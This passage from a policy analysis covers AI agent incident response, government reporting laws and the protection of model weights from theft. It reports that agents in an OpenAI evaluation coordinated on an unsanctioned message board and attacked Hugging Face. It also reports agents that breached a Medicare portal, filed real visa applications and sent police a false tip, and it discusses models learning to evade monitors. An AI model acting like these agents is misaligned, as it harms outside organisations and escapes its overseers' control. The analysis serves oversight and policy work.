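Green advises companies to check before an incident whether keeping all this material fits their rules on deleting data and protecting privacy, since the records may contain customers' information. Nelson and colleagues mention the cost of keeping both the data and the equipment needed to read it. A saved copy of a large model is of limited use without the computing power to run it.

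#### Authority to shut down

SP 800-61 recommends a written policy stating which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. An organisation's leaders may reserve the most disruptive decisions for themselves, but this could be dangerous if an AI agent is acting quickly and the responsible executive is asleep.

The October practices call for automatically shutting down the affected agent runs and pausing similar agents. Operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and failed controls. The policies should also cover monitors that stop working or are tampered with, because an agent nobody can observe could do something wrong without anyone noticing.

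Responders to ordinary attacks sometimes let an intruder continue in an isolated environment so they can learn more. Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can give the intruder time to compromise other systems, and advise responders to consult lawyers first. A developer has less reason to take this risk with its own agent, because it can preserve the weights and the environment to study later.

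Stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. It may have obtained passwords, installed code that starts again later or opened a hidden channel to other agents. Responders therefore have to revoke the passwords, rebuild affected environments and search for anything the agent left behind.

#### Root causes

Nelson and colleagues want investigators to establish the sequence of events and look for underlying causes, including systemic ones. For example, if an agent reaches the internet through a badly configured filter, investigators should also ask why the agent tried, why the monitor missed it and why nobody checked the filter before the test. If the test rewards agents for finding the answers by any means, the next agent will have the same reason to look for another way out, even after the filter is repaired.

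Under the practices, developers should also check similar agents for involvement in the incident or for failures of the same controls. A finding about one agent may apply to thousands of others that use the same model and software.

Developers may be reluctant to look beyond a simple technical mistake if the deeper cause is a decision by their managers. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board to investigate major incidents involving cybersecurity and AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, but its investigators would have less reason than the developer to blame only a technical mistake.

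#### Conditions for restarting

Before resuming, operators should meet several conditions:

- They have rebuilt the system from verified copies of the weights, software and settings.
- They have patched or reported the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited.
- They have checked that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.
- They have tested whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.
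- They have recorded the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and senior leaders are satisfied with that risk.

Replaying the incident is a useful test. If the new controls miss the same actions, the operator is not ready. But passing shows only that the controls catch an attack the operator already knows about, and the agent may find a different one.

Incidents during training require extra care because penalising a model each time the monitor catches it may teach it to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. They state this aim clearly, but achieving it is still a research problem.

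The company's senior leaders still decide when to restart, and they will be under pressure to release a model. The agencies recommend that independent auditors assess the controls, but the auditors cannot veto the decision.

#### Notice to others

The agencies recommend notifying every party whose systems the agent compromised, including those it used only to reach another target. Developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. A victim can then search the right period in its logs and compare what the agent wrote with what happened on its own systems.

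The developer should next meet its legal reporting duties. It can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, their causes and any damage to computer systems. The final practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case for testing these ideas is from July 2026, three months before the agencies published them. During an OpenAI evaluation of AI agents' cyber abilities, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and contemporary reporting by Fortune and Axios give the following sequence.

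| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

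OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim disclosed it. This suggests a failure of detection, because a developer should ideally notice agents leaving a test before anyone outside does.

In SP 800-61, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report problems, for example when someone claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs. The October practices also recommend such channels. But a victim can use them only after discovering where the attack came from. Until then, it may need help from an ISAC, CISA or a cloud provider that can compare technical traces from several companies.

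METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

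These findings show why investigating similar agents matters. An investigator who looked only at the first suspicious run could have missed hundreds of others, and stopping that run would not have ended the attack. The findings also show why a report should cover more than system compromise. Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had touched, but developers designing the next evaluation also need to know what goals the agents were pursuing and how they came to cooperate.

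The attack meets the definition of a control incident if the agents acted without instruction from OpenAI or an adversary, as METR's account suggests. Their task was to demonstrate cyber skills, but it did not permit them to target a real company. The agents' messages to one another do not obviously change the classification, because the definition covers actions by several agents together. Treating each agent as merely following another's orders would be unhelpful, because the definition would then exclude the whole group.

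The reports appeared 44 days after the attack ended. That left time for a detailed analysis, and the work of two outside organisations gave readers more than the developer's own account. But other developers running similar tests could have used a short warning much earlier, even if it included only the fact that isolated agents had found a way to communicate.

### What the victims need

In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in detail that the October practices neglect the agents' victims. He objects that the definitions exclude actions caused by prompt injection. The distinction matters to the developer, but the victim has an intruder in its systems whoever gave the agent its instructions.

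He also argues that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Access tokens work like temporary keys to online services. A developer may stop an agent and revoke the tokens the developer controls, but a token issued by the victim keeps working until the victim finds and cancels it.

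A victim that is notified late can lose evidence of the breach. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. If such an organisation learns of a breach on day 84, it has six days to save the earliest records of it. If it learns after four months, those records have already been deleted.

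The Mitiga co-founder recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, keeping an inventory of deployed agents and writing notification terms into contracts with the agents' vendors. He also wants companies that use agents to publish their near-misses.

The agencies can answer that they wrote the practices for a different audience. CISA said the guidance is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Fixing the problem at the developer protects every possible victim at once, and the practices ask developers to notify anyone their agents harm. An organisation that finds an intruder, whether a person or an agent, can already use SP 800-61. NIST has also said that later phases of its work may cover agentic AI.

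This is a good defence of the document but a weaker one of the guidance as a whole. A hospital can use SP 800-61 to remove an agent from its network, but it depends on the developer's goodwill to learn what the agent did and why. The most useful addition would be a short, fixed deadline for developers to notify victims, even if their investigation is unfinished. Potential victims could also keep their access logs for at least a year, which would cost money but protect them against late notice of any attack.

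### What NIST plans to write next

NIST's Internal Report 8621, on the May workshop, sets out plans for filling some of the gaps. NIST is considering a two-part revision of SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm.

The hijacked agent and the stolen weights would belong in Part A, and the wrong drug dose in Part B. An agent that exceeds its limits during training or evaluation already falls under the October practices, but one that does so after release, as in the deletion of PocketOS's database, would probably belong in Part B.

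Part A should be easier to write, because NIST has published guidance on cybersecurity incidents for decades and can adapt familiar methods. Part B would have to cover events as different as a medical error, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions and a failure at a power plant. In May, Raunak and Cihon had said that NIST planned to begin with two projects, one of which was recommendations on misuse and malfunction, so it is a little discouraging that the report describes Part B as only "possible".

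NIST also plans to examine how organisations should log the activity of AI systems, which could lead to an update of SP 800-92, its guide to log management. The update would cover events in a model's life cycle, technical measurements, the origins of data and models, and evidence for investigations. In the hospital case, an investigator would need to know which version of the chatbot answered the nurse, what instructions it had and which documents it consulted. If the supplier has since replaced the model without recording the change, the cause may be impossible to establish.

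The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI more broadly. The draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, has three focus areas:

- **Secure:** protecting AI systems and their components from attack.
- **Defend:** using AI to improve an organisation's cybersecurity.
- **Thwart:** preparing for attackers who use AI.

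The profile sets priorities under all six functions of the framework, including Respond and Recover. It complements SP 800-61 by helping an organisation decide, before an incident, what to prepare for. Nelson noted that the "Thwart" area already addresses attackers who use AI, which should make it easier to avoid repeating that advice in the revised SP 800-61.

Participants at a workshop on the profile asked for consistent terms and practical examples, and asked how stable the profile would remain (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*, 2026). Stability is a problem for a document about AI because a company may spend a year adapting its procedures to a list of threats that changes in the meantime. In August 2026 NIST published another workshop summary, Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*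 (2026), and still listed the profile as a draft. Even the finished version will offer little help with incidents such as a wrong drug dose, because its subject is cybersecurity.

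## What developers must report to governments, and when

Under the October practices, a developer whose agent breaks its limits may tell the federal government but does not have to. Several laws, however, require reports by a deadline. California's has applied since January 2026, as Tam notes in a blog post for the law firm Baker McKenzie, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models.

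### The laws compared

The other two states, New York and Illinois, took most of their wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 but replaced the text before it took effect. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives the reporting duty as it stands in the state's code. Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The official text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

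Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets out the reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice adds detail, including deadlines. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
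| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | A critical safety incident | The same | The same | A serious incident |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved |
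| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
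| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states have a second, shorter deadline. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

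The American penalties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so. Even for a company just above the threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of revenue. A developer deciding whether to disclose something embarrassing is likely to worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

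When a reporting deadline starts matters almost as much as how long it is. Suppose engineers notice strange log entries on a Monday, and the company's lawyers conclude three weeks later that the event qualifies as an incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers reached that conclusion. This argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. But all these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so they don't start if the company never checks its logs.

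Outside testers complicate this further. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe how Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. The state laws do not say whether a developer has "discovered" something that only its contractor has noticed.

The first report can be very short. California's form must cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later. The Illinois form covers the same four points, but the law requires developers to give only the first three.

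State officials then decide what to do with the report. In California they may forward it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. Each state will also publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the laws requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model.

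Large developers must also send officials a summary, normally every three months, of how their internal use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Most of the breakouts of 2026 happened during internal work such as training and testing, so these summaries could in principle warn the state before an incident. But they summarize the developer's own risk assessments, so they will understate any danger the developer has underestimated.

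#### How federal guidance could become binding

The three laws allow a developer to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules if state officials have designated it as at least roughly equivalent. A developer that chooses a designated document and then fails to follow it breaks state law. California could therefore make a voluntary federal guide enforceable against any developer that chose it.

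The October practices would probably not qualify as they stand, since they make reporting to the government voluntary and set no deadline. Illinois is stricter than the others and will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. New York wants copies of the federal reports at the same time as federal authorities get them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use the same definition for the reporting duty. An event is a critical safety incident if it falls into one of four categories:

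1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

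A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

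These conditions exclude many serious incidents. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer has nothing to report under the first category unless somebody gets hurt. In the pump controller case, the developer might have no duty to report even if the foreign group used the model to write its attack code and then poisoned a town's water, killing 60 people. People would have directed the cyberattack, the model would have given no help with a listed weapon (unless a prosecutor counted the poisoned water as a chemical weapon), and nobody would have lost control of the model.

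California's legislature chose to define incidents this narrowly. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that causes property damage. The law could therefore protect an employee who reports a theft that the company does not have to report.

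Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it is the most likely to cover an agent that escapes from a test. A developer would have to decide whether the agent deceived it or merely did something unexpected, and whether the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI was testing their cyber skills and had not designed the test to provoke deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But using a hidden channel may not count as deceiving the developer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout through November 2026 clearly met the states' definition.

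### The European dispute over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is an awkward first case because it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which would cover the attack, but the guidelines are not binding.

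OpenAI's signature on the code of practice strengthens the office's position. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on 25 July. But the code is meant to help companies fulfil the Act's duty, so OpenAI could argue that the code cannot extend that duty to incidents the Act leaves out.

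If the narrow reading is right, the company was not required to file the report and probably did not break the law by making it too short. The AI Office may not need to win this argument, because the AI Act also allows the Commission to request information from a provider and to fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers, whether or not anything counts as a serious incident.

Because the inquiry followed OpenAI's own report, it may discourage other developers from reporting incidents when it is unclear whether they meet the definition. But if the office had accepted a thin report, other developers would have learned that a few vague paragraphs are enough. The Commission could encourage disclosure by stating that it will not penalise companies for reporting borderline incidents, while still insisting on complete answers to follow-up questions.

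### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would introduce mandatory incident reporting, along with audits and ways of shutting down dangerous systems, but none has become law. The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments and public pressure.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, although President Trump called them "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). A board that learns of an incident from the external auditor may still decide not to tell anyone outside the company.

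Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days later to coordinate AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

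This demand probably binds no one. A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement, and a company that ignored this one would have broken no reporting law. The statement also left unclear which events count and how soon "immediately" is. A developer might obey anyway, because the government can use other powers against a company whose conduct it dislikes, as the Commerce Department had shown in June when it required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

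Clayton went further in an interview on 17 October, saying that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk reports that he also said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. His view of responsibility does not match the criminal law very well. Fischer and Presta point out that the federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted without instructions.

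At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. The process is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to Stan, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so Michael would have to build a voluntary system unless the task force later recommends otherwise.

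That process would cover jailbreaks as well as the control incidents in the October practices. Developers could therefore face two federal reporting channels with different definitions, and they might have to use both if an agent breaks out. A single form that officials distribute to the right agencies would be simpler for engineers who are still trying to contain the incident.

The government does not appear to have published a finished process by the end of November, although the task force met again on 12 November. Stan counts the task force's 120-day working period from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which would give it until 12 February 2027. MeriTalk mentions the 120 days alongside the task force's creation on 4 October. If the period began then, the recommendations would be due on 1 February.

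### Three late disclosures

A report can be late because the developer did not notice the incident or because it noticed and waited. These failures need different remedies, and the 2026 cases below include both. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case.

| | OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | Anthropic's visa applications | Anthropic's tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
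| What the agent did | Breached a portal for Medicare statistics | Submitted 20 incomplete applications on a live government website | Sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide |
| When | 18 June | Between May and August | July |
| Delay before the developer noticed | About 53 days | Not public | 72 days |
| Delay before it told the affected party | About a month | Not public | Two weeks at most |
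| Notice | 10 September | By early October | Early October |
| Clear duty to report under SB 53? | No | No | No |

#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the portal. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. If so, OpenAI discovered the breach around 10 August, roughly 53 days after the agent entered the portal and roughly 31 days before the company notified Australia.

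The second delay occurred because OpenAI chose to finish its internal investigation before sharing its findings. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short message in August would have given Australian officials another month to investigate.

SB 53 was in force, but the breach does not fit its categories. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the acts that can make a risk catastrophic, but this one fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has shown that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category requires. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. It is not clear that Australia's data breach scheme would have helped either, because it requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, not the intruder.

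If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had until about 25 August to report it under California's rule and until about 13 August under New York's, counting from 10 August. The report would have gone to an emergency office in California or a financial regulator in New York. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass reports to the federal government and to agencies within the state, but does not mention foreign governments. The Australian government would still have depended on OpenAI, or an American official, choosing to tell it.

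#### The visa applications

Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer, none of the 20 applications was processed, the department said nobody had compromised its systems, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

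Hoefer and MeriTalk report when the model filed the applications but not when Anthropic noticed them, so their accounts don't show how long each of the two delays lasted. Anthropic probably did not notice the first applications in May, since it is unlikely that it would have let the model continue until August. If so, detection took at least several weeks and possibly months.

The episode fits the October definition of a control incident fairly well, because the model went beyond the limits of its task without being told to. It also shows how much that definition differs from the states' definition, since nobody was hurt, nothing was stolen and no computer was broken into. But the model went from a practice form to a real government procedure 20 times, and an official responsible for a visa system would want to know early about that kind of repeated failure.

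#### The false homicide tip

The Philadelphia case is almost the reverse of the Medicare one. Anthropic did not notice the tip for 72 days, but told the police fairly soon after it did. The police criticised what they described as a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

A 72-hour deadline would have changed little in this case, since the clock would have started only in late September. The incident also would not have qualified under SB 53, because sending the police a false tip is not among the crimes the law lists and the tip caused no injury. It could still have done real damage if it had led detectives to an innocent person.

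These cases suggest that a shorter deadline could have saved up to a month for OpenAI and about a week for Anthropic's tip, where the other ten weeks depended on monitoring. Legislators who only shorten the deadline would therefore leave most of the delay, and might give companies a reason not to look closely at their logs.

### The case for reporting more

The gap between these events and what the state laws cover is the strongest argument for a wider definition of a reportable incident. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that incident reports would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerged that could threaten the public. Agents that break into foreign government websites are surely evidence of such capabilities, but the law's definition is largely limited to incidents that cause deaths or enormous losses.

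According to Hoefer, GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Hoefer takes a similar view, arguing that near-misses can show what nearly fails again and again, whereas an accident shows what failed once. With enough reports, officials could see which safeguards usually catch an agent, and which behaviour looks alarming in tests but rarely leads to harm. The second use is often overlooked but should appeal to developers, because it could spare them pointless precautions.

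*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, is more cautious about California. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules, and says the state will need to make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents. It also lists the sorting of incident reports among the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Since finishing the report, one of its writers has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and another has moved to the developer Anthropic.

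California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November that go considerably further. Random Lengths News reports that they include wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would change the purpose of reports, which officials can currently review and pass on. To order a shutdown, an official would need the report within hours, with enough technical detail to be sure of stopping the right system.

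Most of these proposals would need new legislation, but New York may be able to act sooner. Its law authorises the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. The office might use this power to request data on near-misses, though a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately limited the duty to critical incidents.

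#### The Frontier Model Forum's objections

The Medicare case weakens the Frontier Model Forum's argument for deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, because OpenAI took that time and later said that doing so had been the mistake. A short deadline is reasonable if the first notice can be incomplete, and the state laws already permit amendments. An engineer can report that an agent entered a portal on 18 June before knowing why it did.

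Very short deadlines can slow the response to an incident, because the people who write the notice are often the ones trying to stop the agent. A developer that reports every suspicion within hours will also sometimes blame its own model for an attack that somebody else carried out. Requiring a few facts within three days and the causes later seems a fair compromise.

The Forum's concern about accidentally triggering a reporting duty is stronger, particularly for near-misses. A large test may involve more than a thousand agents. If every blocked attempt to log in to an outside server counted as a reportable near-miss, a developer could have to file hundreds of notices in an afternoon. Officials could then miss the important ones, as with the volume of reports sent to the CyberTipline.

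A reporting trigger that engineers can check in the logs would be better than words such as "foreseeable" and "significant", which would not help them decide which attempts to report. For example, the law could require developers to notify the government within 72 hours whenever an agent, without authorisation, enters an outside organisation's computer system or sends the organisation a message or form. That rule would have covered the portal, the visa applications and the police tip without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Developers should send the same notice to the affected organisation.

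Near-misses could go into the summaries that large developers already send to the states every three months. Developers would count the attempts their controls had blocked, describe the most worrying ones and say which safeguard had worked. Quarterly reporting would delay the information, but it would keep the volume manageable and reduce the pressure to decide within days whether a failed attempt was dangerous. However, a candid account of what engineers knew can help someone suing the company, so how much developers disclose will depend partly on how the law protects them.

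No reporting trigger works for incidents that nobody notices. The states have some power to make developers look for them, although they have not used it yet. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents, and it can be fined for not following it. If a company promised to review the outside connections of every test within a week, a delay of 72 days would break that promise. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to check each year whether large developers comply with these rules. But the frameworks have to cover only critical incidents, and each company writes its own, so a developer with weak monitoring can still comply by promising very little.

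## Protecting model weights from theft

If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the American state laws require no report until somebody gets hurt. By then the developer cannot get the copy back, so it has to prevent the theft. Much of the vocabulary for discussing prevention comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies.

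### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the product of all the computing power, data and research that a developer put into training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

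If a thief runs the stolen model on private computers, the developer has no account to close. The developer's classifiers are separate systems that do not come with the weights, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In the pump controller case, the foreign group would not need the university researcher's jailbreak if it had stolen the weights.

RAND cites leaks of this kind involving a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither company could take its model back, and RAND counts at least one of the two among the most capable models of its time.

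A stolen model loses its value fairly quickly because other developers catch up. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Claude Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. That would give a thief plenty of time to do damage, but it also makes a defence that holds for a year worth having, even if a determined state would eventually get through.

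#### Other secrets

Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets, because they form a very large file that few people need to read directly. The architecture takes far less information to describe, and many engineers have to know it, so one of them could leak it from memory. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it.

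Research methods are the hardest to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can give them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND identified 44 ways of stealing them and proposed a separate set of five security levels.

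Whether a model's weights or its training methods matter more depends on the thief. A group that wants to attack waterworks next month needs the weights, since it probably could not train a model even with perfect instructions. A rival state with large data centres might prefer the methods, which would help it build the next model as well as the current one. A competitor can also imitate a model without access to the weights by training on its outputs.

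### The attackers and their routes

RAND found 38 ways to steal model weights, and hackers or spies have used the vast majority of them in attacks on other targets. Attackers can exploit flaws in software, steal or guess employees' passwords, or find a copy that somebody forgot to protect. They can also go through a supplier, enter the building, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights.

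The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states, so estimates based on known cases will be too low. Nearly all the experts were unsure about attacks that exploit features specific to AI. RAND's advice on the most capable attackers is therefore based more on informed judgement than on data.

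### The five security levels

RAND defined its security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Individual hackers, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
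| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | State teams that develop tools for one particular target |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 consists mostly of ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication and regular updates. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, tracks every copy and has outsiders review its security. SL2 doesn't protect against employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses this risk mainly by cutting the number of people who can reach the weights. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that restricts what can leave that storage.

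RAND's security levels describe an outcome, which is harder to establish than whether a company has bought certain equipment. RAND offered its lists of measures for information, not as a complete standard that an auditor could enforce. A developer that claims SL3 is giving its own opinion that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights. Others have since begun writing firmer requirements for the highest level in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is now in its first revision.

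### What developers claim, and what outsiders can check

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examines the security frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The three companies drew on a mix of sources, including NIST's catalogue of security controls, an accountants' standard for service providers and RAND's own security levels. Two developers that promise strong protection can therefore mean different things by it.

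Some developers also pay for attack tests. Microsoft and Google have staff who attack the company's own systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside testers for their networks occasionally. These tests help the companies, but customers and officials who never see the results cannot tell which attackers the companies could stop. The 2025 tests by CAISI and Britain's institute don't show this either, since the companies said these dealt with other weaknesses.

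Experience in other industries supports independent checks. American health regulators long relied on organisations to assess themselves, and found widespread violations when they began auditing a sample. In 2019, auditors likewise found that some Defense Department contractors lacked even multifactor authentication, though they had vouched for their own cybersecurity. The department now requires many contractors to hire independent assessors.

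The breakouts of 2026 are indirect evidence about how well AI companies protect model weights. Someone trying to steal weights would also look for forgotten internet connections like the one on Anthropic's test machines, especially unmonitored ones. But the breakouts do not show that anyone could have stolen weights, which the companies may guard much more closely than a test environment.

Outsiders could learn more from the external audits promised in the White House accord if the auditors examine protection against theft as well as dangerous capabilities and publish at least a summary.

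### The main defences

#### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer uses copies of its model weights on the training cluster, in researchers' experiments, in internal products and on the servers that handle customers' requests. Sometimes a customer also runs the model on its own premises. Each copy needs protection, so RAND recommends keeping all of them on a small number of monitored systems.

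Most employees can do their work without access to the model weights. A researcher testing how the model answers a thousand questions can send them through an interface that returns only the answers. RAND recommends keeping such interfaces simple, with as little outside code as possible, because every extra function gives an attacker something else to exploit. Sensitive actions should require approval from more than one person.

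#### Encryption in use

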